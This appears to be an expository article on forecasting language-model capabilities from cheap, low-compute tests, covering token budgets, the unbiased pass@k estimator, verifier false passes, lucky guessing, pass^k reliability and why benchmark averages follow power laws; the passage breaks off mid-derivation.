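# Forecasting what language models can do with more inference compute from cheap tests made before release

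## What it means to forecast capability from cheap tests

Forecasting a language model's capability from cheap tests means measuring how well it does with a little computation and using the results to estimate how well it would do with far more. On many tasks, a model's score keeps rising as it gets more tries or more time, but testers often have the resources to measure only the low end of that range.

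The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a task on which success depends heavily on how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model can read and write. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate computer network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish the task with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also from AISI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded a success rate of zero for the same model instead of 30%.

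A success rate depends on both the model and the conditions of the test. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) writes it as a function, A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B). M is the model and π is the procedure it uses to apply its computation. D is the set of tasks, I the information available to the model, E the environment it works in, H the harness (the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results), and B the budget. Raising B can change A even if M stays the same. It can also change how models compare. On the research tasks of *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which agent leads depends on the dollar budget per run.

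Even at one budget, the right measure depends on the question. The American standards institute NIST gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens each. The model reached step 17 on average and finished once. NIST took the single success as evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. The success is good evidence that the model can do this at all, but a poor guide to how often an attack would work.

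AISI recommends a capability curve, which plots the score on a set of tasks against the compute the model was allowed. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more compute. If the curve has flattened, more compute adds almost nothing, at least under the same test procedure.

### Tokens, attempts and budgets

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. Evaluators measure it in tokens, attempts, arithmetic operations or money. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, so 100 million tokens is about 75 million words. No model writes that much on one task, but the count also includes input. An agent, which is a model that repeatedly issues commands and reads the results, rereads the record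 of its work at each turn, and each rereading adds input tokens. The total also includes reasoning tokens, which the model produces before its visible answer and which OpenAI bills as output.

A token budget is the most tokens a model may read and write on one task before the tester stops the run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and reasoning tokens toward the budget. Their budgets far exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so their harness replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. A run may end well below its budget, so a careful evaluator reports the number of tokens actually used alongside the limit.

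An attempt is one independent run, from the start of the task to a scored result, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. The success rate of a single attempt is pass@1, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

The verifier is the check that determines whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), a proof checker, a vote among answers or another language model acting as judge. Its strictness affects the score. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the AI research group Epoch AI, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI counts a task as solved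 only when every test passes, so a program that fails a single test is scored as a failure.

The same amount of compute can go into one long run (serial scaling) or several separate runs (parallel scaling). The choice matters a great deal for The Last Ones, because no tested model has finished it within 10 million tokens. Ten runs of that length use as much compute as one run of 100 million tokens, but each would stop too early. On a question that a model can answer with a short stretch of reasoning, ten separate attempts may work better than one long run.

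### Three shapes of curve

Budgets range from thousands of tokens to billions, so evaluators usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Three kinds of curve are common on these charts, and they lead to very different forecasts.

Suppose a model fails 90% of the time with one unit of compute. Under an exponential law, each further unit multiplies the failure rate by 0.9. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by a fixed factor, here one half. Under a log-linear law, each tenfold increase subtracts a fixed number of percentage points from the failure rate, here 15.

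| Units of compute, k | Exponential: 0.9^k | Power law: 0.9 × k^(−0.301) | Log-linear: 0.9 − 0.15 × log₁₀ k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 73.1% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 45% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 22.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 11.3% | 45% |

Someone who measured only at one and two units would rank the power law first, with the fewest failures. By ten units the exponential has fewer, and by a hundred it has almost none left, while the power law still has more than a fifth. The early points barely separate the curves, so a forecaster needs some other reason to expect one shape over another.

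The exponential is a straight line on a chart when only the failure axis is logarithmic, the power law when both axes are, and the log-linear curve when only the compute axis is. The log-linear trend cannot continue forever, because in this example it would reach zero failures at a million units of compute and then go negative.

All three occur in practice. Independent attempts at one task give the exponential, because if each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones is the observed 3 in 10, ten new attempts would all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. Averages over a whole benchmark often follow a power law instead, which *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain.

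In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI found that success rates rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. It gains 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend held, the model would succeed about 35% of the time at 100 million tokens.

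### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer wants to use perhaps 100 attempts at each task to predict a finished model's pass@10,000, the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds. Each attempt stays the same length, and only the number of attempts grows. Because the attempts are independent, the developer could calculate pass@k for any k if they knew each task's single-attempt success rate. But that rate is difficult to estimate for the hardest tasks, where it is so close to zero that 100 attempts may not produce a single success.

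There is no such formula for forecasting longer runs. A tester might stop the model at 2 million tokens and want to know its success rate at 50 million. What happens after the cutoff depends on what the model found, broke or misunderstood before it, so the longer run can't be treated as 25 independent short ones. Testers can infer results at smaller budgets from a 50-million-token run by recording when the model reached the solution, but they can't infer the results of longer runs from shorter ones in the same way. AISI lists as an open question whether lower-budget runs can substitute for high-budget ones, and has begun to develop methods for this.

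The remaining forecast is for a model that nobody has trained yet. A developer trains several small models by the same recipe with increasing amounts of compute, scores them all with the same test procedure, and extends the trend to a larger model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 because it believed that knowing a model's capabilities before training improves decisions about safety and deployment. Such forecasts have proved hard even for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the log of the probability a model assigns to the right answer follows training compute closely, but accuracy follows it much less closely.

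Mixing these up leads to errors. A tester who ran The Last Ones a hundred times at 10 million tokens would see a hundred failures, and the formula for repeated attempts would then give a zero chance of success for any number of attempts. That forecast might be right for more runs of 10 million tokens, but it would be badly wrong for one run of 100 million. A forecaster also can't simply reuse an old model's curve for a new one, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

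### When an evaluation is scaling-predictable

An evaluation is scaling-predictable if we can forecast its score at high compute, with a known error, from measurements at low compute. Schaeffer and colleagues use the term in their 2025 paper on repeated sampling, where compute means the number of attempts, and in their 2024 paper, where it means training compute. A scaling-predictable evaluation must meet three conditions, and it may meet them for one kind of forecast but not for another.

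Forecasting from low-compute tests requires a score that changes smoothly with compute. *Gym-Anything* (2026) reports how Google's Gemini 3 Flash performed on long tasks in ordinary computer software, under different limits on the number of steps. Its pass rate rose unevenly, from 2.0% at about 50 steps to 2.5% at about 100, 6.5% at 200, 7.5% at 400 and 11.5% at 1,300. A log-linear forecast from the first two points gives a little over 4% at 1,300 steps, far below the actual result. This is probably because most of the tasks cannot be finished in under 100 steps, so the first two scores mostly reflected the step limit. A forecast from the points at 200 and 400 steps is closer, but still only about 9%.

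Small runs must also measure the score finely enough to distinguish a low success rate from zero. With N attempts at a task, a tester cannot measure a success rate below about 1/N. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and the result will look the same as if the model could never do the task. Partial credit can help. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones without ever finishing, which is far more informative than a zero, but testers would still have to show that step counts predict completions. Earlier work cited by Schaeffer and colleagues found that coarse scores and small samples can also make progress look sudden when ability grew steadily.

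Finally, someone must have checked past forecasts against high-compute runs. The usual method is backtesting, which means hiding a known high-compute result, forecasting it from the low-compute data, and comparing the two. Without this step, a forecast may be correct, but nobody can reliably estimate its error. Little data is suitable for backtesting. Schaeffer and colleagues used synthetic data they had generated themselves, so they knew the right answer, but their method may do worse on real benchmarks. Suitable data is even scarcer for forecasts about larger models. Of the five model families in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), only one was designed as a series of sizes trained with the same recipe, which makes it hard to tell whether a forecasting error comes from the method or from the models.

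### Why the forecast matters before release

Testers outside the developing company often get a new model shortly before its release. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute described having a short time to learn as much as possible and write up the risks. Some runs would take too long for this, such as a single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, which lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI reports that many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1–10, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

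Tests usually become expensive because they require many runs. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Making ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost $10,000 at $10 a run, and $2.6 million at MirrorCode's $2,600 a run.

Unlike testers, users such as companies, criminal groups or states may care about a single task and can spend their whole budget on it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of someone seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, who needs high performance on a few questions and has no reason to spread the money evenly over a benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want performance measured at both ends of the curve, with high budgets showing what well-resourced actors could achieve and low budgets showing what everyone else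 could. As the price of a token falls after release, more people can afford token budgets that were too expensive for the testers.

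## Measuring success over repeated attempts

A tester could measure pass@5 by making five attempts at each task and noting whether any succeeded. That gives one yes or no per task, and another five attempts might easily give a different answer. A more reliable estimate comes from making more than five attempts and using all of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this, developed for OpenAI's early programming model Codex, and most later studies of repeated attempts use it.

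### The estimator

The tester makes N attempts at each task, counts the successes C, and computes

pass@k = 1 − choose(N − C, k) / choose(N, k)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this value over all tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, picked from the N, that contain no success.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and the tester wants to estimate pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to pick five attempts out of 20, and 8,568 of them include neither success. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447.

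Putting the observed success rate, 2/20 = 0.1, directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.410 for k = 5, but this shortcut gives too low a result on average. It would be correct if the tester knew that the true rate was exactly 10%, but the 10% is an estimate, and the errors in it don't cancel out. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and the estimate comes out at 5% half the time and 15% the other half. The shortcut turns these estimates into 22.6% and 55.6%, which average 39.1% instead of 41.0%. Pass@k rises more and more slowly as p grows, so overestimating p adds less than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. For a task with a true rate of 10% and 20 real attempts, the shortcut averages 37.8%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when N is more than five times k. Since the bias shrinks as N grows, a model scored this way can also look better because its testers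 made more attempts.

The estimator has no such bias. The attempts in any particular group of k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of failed groups also averages (1 − p)^k. The estimator needs N to be at least k, because a tester with 20 attempts cannot pick a group of 50. When N is smaller than k, no other formula based on N attempts can be unbiased for every p, because its average is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, and pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. When N equals k, the estimator returns only 0 or 1 for each task, so it is as noisy as the naive method. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100.

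The binomial coefficients soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so software instead multiplies C small factors of the form 1 − k/i, one for each i from N − C + 1 to N. In the example, the product is (1 − 5/19) × (1 − 5/20) = 0.553, the same share of failed groups as before.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which gives an estimated pass@5 of 91.7%. But the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a pass@5 between 29% and more than 99%.

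Coverage must be calculated for each task before averaging over tasks. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting a benchmark's average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates coverage whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on about 27% of its attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems. At that rate, the formula predicts coverage of practically 100% after 100 attempts, but measured coverage is 82.9%. Most of the successes come from easy problems, and further attempts at a problem already solved don't increase coverage. For a single task, by contrast, putting the measured success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low.

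More attempts per task also cannot make up for having few tasks. Two attempts at the same task tend to have the same result because the task is equally difficult both times. If ρ is the correlation between them, n attempts per task estimate the benchmark's pass@1 as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts per task would. Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks. At those values, even 10,000 attempts per task are equivalent to only about two independent ones. A tester who wants pass@1 should therefore use the budget for more tasks. Measuring pass@1,000 still requires at least 1,000 attempts per task, and a tester who cannot make that many has to forecast it.

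The curve also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one small Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. A curve measured at a single temperature may understate what the model can do with few attempts or with many.

With agents, the attempts must also be independent. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on office work such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. They reset the databases before every attempt, because a record changed in one attempt could help or hinder the next.

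### Up to 10,000 attempts per task

Chen and colleagues had stopped at k = 100. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, went a hundred times further and asked whether coverage would keep rising. They used five sets of tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How an attempt is scored |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 grade-school word problems | Final answer matches the key |
| MATH | 128 harder competition problems | Final answer matches the key |
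| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 problems stated in the proof language Lean | Proof checker |
| CodeContests | Competitive programming problems | Input-output tests |
| SWE-bench Lite | Real bug reports and requests from GitHub | The project's own unit tests |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite needs more context than those models could handle, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue instead. Each attempt was a full agent run, in which the model searched and edited the code over many turns. Brown and colleagues repeated the MATH and CodeContests tests with the Llama-3-8B base model, two of Google's Gemma models and eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

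Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose with more attempts in almost every case. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests rose from 0.02% to 7.1% over 10,000 attempts. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a single attempt with a different model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are now far out of date, but many later papers reuse the data.

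Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are both negative. With one attempt, k^b is 1 and coverage is exp(a), so a is the logarithm of pass@1. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage climbs towards 100%. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures, 15.9% and 56%, has a = −1.84 and b = −0.209. At five attempts it gives 26.9%, not far from the measured 29.6%. This only checks the curve between two known points, which is much easier than forecasting beyond them.

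The formula does not always fit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's curve on MiniF2F-MATH visibly departs from it, and all the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 attempts, which no choice of a and b can produce. Under the formula, every model also eventually reaches 100%, which can't be right if there are tasks a model can't solve. Brown and colleagues chose the formula because OpenAI had used a similar curve for GPT-4's training compute. Later work explained the curve by how widely tasks differ in difficulty.

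More recent models show coverage levelling off sooner. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 unpublished, very hard mathematics problems:

| Attempts | Coverage | Points added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

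GPT-5's gains shrank with each doubling of attempts, whereas a log-linear curve would have added the same amount each time. Epoch AI extended the shrinking gains and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. To check this, it picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. This rules out a large number of unsolved problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more attempts. However, even with the 32 earlier attempts included, 132 failures on a problem are still compatible with a success rate of about 2% per attempt.

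Epoch AI also estimated that all the models it had tried would stay below 70%, even when run repeatedly. Newer models have since gone well past that. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all earlier models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four more that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later test in which GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems in that tier at least once in ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive version, solved 38% in one attempt.

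### From many attempts to one answer

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone using the model also has to identify the correct one. A proof checker can do this for Lean proofs, whereas a user with conflicting answers to a word problem has no answer key to check them against.

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an answer from repeated attempts: taking the most common final answer, taking the attempt that a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers) scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same hundredfold increase, accuracy with the best of the three methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

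Voting stops helping because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more votes lower accuracy. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among three attempts is right 35% of the time and a vote among 101 only about 2%, even though at least one of the 101 is almost certain to be correct. Bay and Yearick show that voting accuracy across a benchmark levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. In 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems, coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy stopped rising at 45%, after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Voting did better than that because wrong answers are often scattered among many values, so the correct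 answer can win without a majority.

A reward model can in principle pick out a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts, but only if it scores that answer above every wrong one. Each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to score too high. Brown and colleagues checked 105 pieces of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers by hand and found that over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a better reward model would have had sound reasoning to detect.

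*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a useful way to express the problem. It takes the gain from pass@1 to pass@k, which is what a perfect judge would deliver, and asks how much of it a real selection method keeps:

share kept = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

This gives very different values when applied to published results. One comes from *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of questions that need long web searches, where the best method was to take the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence. Another is for Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions. Chen and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token.

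| Model and benchmark | Attempts | pass@1 | pass@k | Selected answer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, HumanEval | 100 | 37.7% | 77.5% | 44.5% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | 98.4% | 41.4% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LoHoSearch | 16 | 9.3% | 38.3% | 24.6% | 53% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the share of the gain that selection recovers falls as attempts are added and selection stops improving. In the MATH row, that share was 24% at 100 attempts. Still, selection misses almost half the gain for the newest model in the table, and on some tasks it recovers almost none. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click on a screen. With eight tries each and a perfect judge, their accuracy would have risen by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points. Choosing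 the most central of the eight proposed locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. The correct locations were often in a small minority, far from the rest.

A forecast of pass@10,000 is a forecast of usable capability only when someone can easily tell which attempts succeeded. This is often the case for cyberattacks, since an attacker can test whether a stolen password works, but much less so for advice that the user can't check.

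### When the verifier makes mistakes

Even tasks with automatic checks have a weaker form of this problem. Unit tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so an incorrect program may happen to pass them all. A single attempt seldom produces such a program, but thousands of attempts are more likely to produce at least one.

If a model solves a task 0.1% of the time and the tests wrongly pass 1% of its incorrect programs, 1,000 attempts will produce, on average, one correct program and about ten incorrect ones that pass. Only 9.1% of the passing programs are correct (0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01)).

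| Attempts | Reported pass@k | True pass@k | Chance that a program passes and the first to do so is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 66.9% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

At 100 attempts the reported score is seven times too high. A user who keeps trying until a program passes will end up with a correct one 9.1% of the time, however large the budget. On a task that the model solves half the time, the same tests would be adequate, since 99% of the programs that pass would be correct. The reliability of a pass depends on how the false-pass rate compares with the true success rate, so tests that work well on most of a benchmark can still be useless on its hardest tasks, where large numbers of attempts make the most difference.

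In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, until a program passed the original tests. They then checked that program against a much larger set of tests that the models never saw. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Even with unlimited retries, several of these models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study.

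The false passes also became more common as the number of attempts grew. Each attempt is independent, but easy tasks usually pass the tests early, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simple model in which 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. Before the first attempt, a task has a 42% chance of being hard. If that attempt fails the tests, the chance rises to 83%, and after a second failure to 97%. On easy tasks 96% of passing programs are correct, but on hard ones only 37% are, so a program that passes after two failures is probably wrong.

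There can therefore be a best number of attempts even if compute is free. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models examined this way. When they assumed enough harm, it was zero. For some models the false-pass rate rose only slowly and the best number was much higher, and the paper does not explain the difference. Its exercises also had notably thin tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, more than one in ten passing programs was wrong. Better tests would raise the ceiling, though removing it would require tests with no false passes.

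Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran CodeContests' own reference solutions through its tests, and on 35 of 122 problems at least one supposedly correct solution failed. Some problems have several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. This lowers measured coverage, though extra attempts can partly make up for it by eventually producing the expected output. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky tests, which could pass and fail the same program on different runs. Removing those tasks barely changed the overall curve.

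A tester can check for false passes without rewriting the benchmark. Tasks with only one or two passes in hundreds of attempts are suspicious, and there are usually few enough of these passes to read by hand.

### Lucky guesses

A benchmark with short answers can mislead even if its answer key is perfect, because repeated guesses can succeed by chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94% (1 − 0.75^10). Open questions are harder to guess, but many have a fairly small set of likely answers, such as small whole numbers in school mathematics.

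In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how many MATH problems could be answered correctly by guessing. For every test problem, they submitted the same k answers, which were the most common ones in the training problems. With 1,000 guesses, at least one was correct for 73% of the test problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 attempts, but ten attempts followed by 990 of these guesses reached 91%.

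This changes how to interpret a striking result in Brown and colleagues' paper. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The list of common answers does better with only 1,000 attempts, so the 57% is not good evidence of hidden mathematical ability. Yona and colleagues found that every Pythia model did worse than the list. They also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the largest of the family, had reached the right answer, and nine of them had faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that stronger models also reached some right answers through faulty reasoning, and that drawing more samples did not fix the problem.

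Yona and colleagues suggest reporting the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a model achieves: (model coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage). For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 1,000 attempts, this is (0.97 − 0.73) / 0.27, or 89%. For the Pythia models, it is negative. The other remedy is to write questions whose answers can't be guessed. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so Epoch AI could treat a single success in 32 runs as real.

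### Choosing what to report

The same attempts can yield at least four different scores.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does one attempt work? |
| pass@k | Can the model succeed within k attempts, if someone can recognise success? |
| Selected-answer accuracy | How often is the answer right that the user actually receives? |
| Success on all k attempts, or pass^k | Can someone rely on the model every time? |

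The estimator for pass^k is similar to the one for pass@k. *WRIT* (2026) gives it as choose(C, k) / choose(N, k), averaged over tasks. A model that succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts has an estimated pass^5 of 3,003 / 15,504, or 19%. The shortcut of raising C/N to the power k overestimates pass^k, giving 24% in this example.

The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it completed 61% on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. Newer models also become less reliable over repeated attempts, but the size of the drop varies widely. Li and colleagues gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at 507 office tasks. Claude Opus 5 fell from a pass@1 of 66.5% to a pass^20 of 47.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. These pass^20 figures come from the shortcut, so the real drops are probably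 somewhat larger.

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, a 66.5% success rate would have given it a pass^20 of about 0.03%. Its actual pass^20 is much higher because it completes nearly half the tasks almost every time and loses most of its points on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, spreads its successes more evenly across tasks. Its pass@1 is 51.7%, and it completes 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20) but only 10.9% in all 20 (pass^20). A company choosing an agent to handle refunds would care about pass^20, while a tester checking whether the model has the ability at all would look at pass@20.

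For a dangerous capability, the choice of measure depends on how a failed attempt affects the person misusing the model. Someone searching for a software flaw on their own computer can test each result and fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, so pass@1,000 is the relevant figure. An intruder in a guarded network may be caught after the first mistake, so pass@1 is much more relevant.

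## Why average success follows a power law in the number of attempts

On a single task with success rate p, the failure rate after k independent attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Brown and colleagues' benchmark averages improve much more slowly. Their formula, rewritten so that a and b are positive, is

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

This is a power law. When pass@k is close to 100%, −log(pass@k) almost equals the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, so the failure rate follows the same law.

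It seems odd that an average of exponentials is not exponential. Dependence between attempts does not seem to be the reason here, because Brown and colleagues drew every attempt afresh from the same prompt, which makes the attempts independent by design. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) does show that similar curves appear if each new attempt adds less independent information than the one before.

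The better explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues develop this explanation fully in their 2025 paper on repeated sampling. They also plotted each task's failure rate separately and found that it fell exponentially as attempts increased. That plot is a weak test, because their estimator uses only the number of successes and gives a nearly exponential curve for any task.

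### From task difficulty to a power law

After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose chance of success per attempt, p, is far above 1/k, and almost certainly not solved those with p far below it. After 1,000 attempts, for example, a task with p = 1% has a 0.004% chance of remaining unsolved, while a task with p = 0.01% has a 90% chance. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k.

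Suppose that the model's single-attempt success rate, p, is below 1 in 10 on 30% of tasks, below 1 in 100 on 10%, and below 1 in 1,000 on 3.3%. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts the failure rate to about a third, which is a power law. The result depends on the hard tail, meaning the tasks with p close to zero.

To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of success rates across tasks. The average failure rate is

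1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

For large k, only small values of p contribute much, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Now suppose that near zero the density is C × p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. The failure rate becomes

1 − pass@k ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp

Substituting z = kp takes k out of the integral:

1 − pass@k ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

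The last integral, with z running from 0 to infinity, is the gamma function Γ(b), a constant for fixed b. Since −log(1 − x) is close to x for small x, −log(pass@k) has the same limiting form as 1 − pass@k.

The share of tasks with p below a small threshold x is proportional to x^b, so the exponent b describes how quickly tasks become rarer as p approaches zero. Lowering the threshold tenfold leaves a tenth as many tasks below it if b = 1, but about a third as many if b = 0.5. Extra attempts therefore help less when b is smaller, because more very hard tasks remain.

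### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. By their sufficiency theorem, if the density of single-attempt success rates p across tasks is C × p^(b−1) near zero, apart from an error that shrinks faster than this term as p approaches zero, then −log(pass@k) approaches C × Γ(b) × k^(−b) as k grows. The rest of the distribution does not affect this limit.

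The necessity theorem is that if −log(pass@k) approaches A × k^(−b), then the density of p near zero must approach (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1). It requires that no fixed share of tasks has p exactly zero and that the density does not oscillate wildly near zero. Even with such oscillations, Karamata's Tauberian theorem still determines the share of tasks with p below any small threshold.

Other distributions give other curves:

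| Success rates across tasks | Failure rate at large k |
|---|---|
| The same p for every task | (1 − p)^k |
| Spread evenly from 0 to c | About 1/(ck) |
| Beta(b, β) | Proportional to k^(−b) |
| Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a minimum of m | Proportional to (1 − m)^k / k |

The last row also explains some log-linear curves. If success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 10,000 and 1, each tenfold increase in attempts raises coverage by about 25 percentage points until k approaches 10,000. After that, the failure rate falls almost exponentially.

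Both theorems describe the limit of very large k and assume the benchmark's tasks are drawn from an infinite population. A real benchmark is finite, so it has a hardest task. Once k is well above 1/p for that task, the average failure rate falls exponentially, even if it appeared to follow a power law at smaller k.

### A worked example

Suppose that success rates follow the distribution Beta(0.5, 4.5), whose density is proportional to p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^3.5. The average is 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5), so pass@1 is 10%. The exact failure rate is

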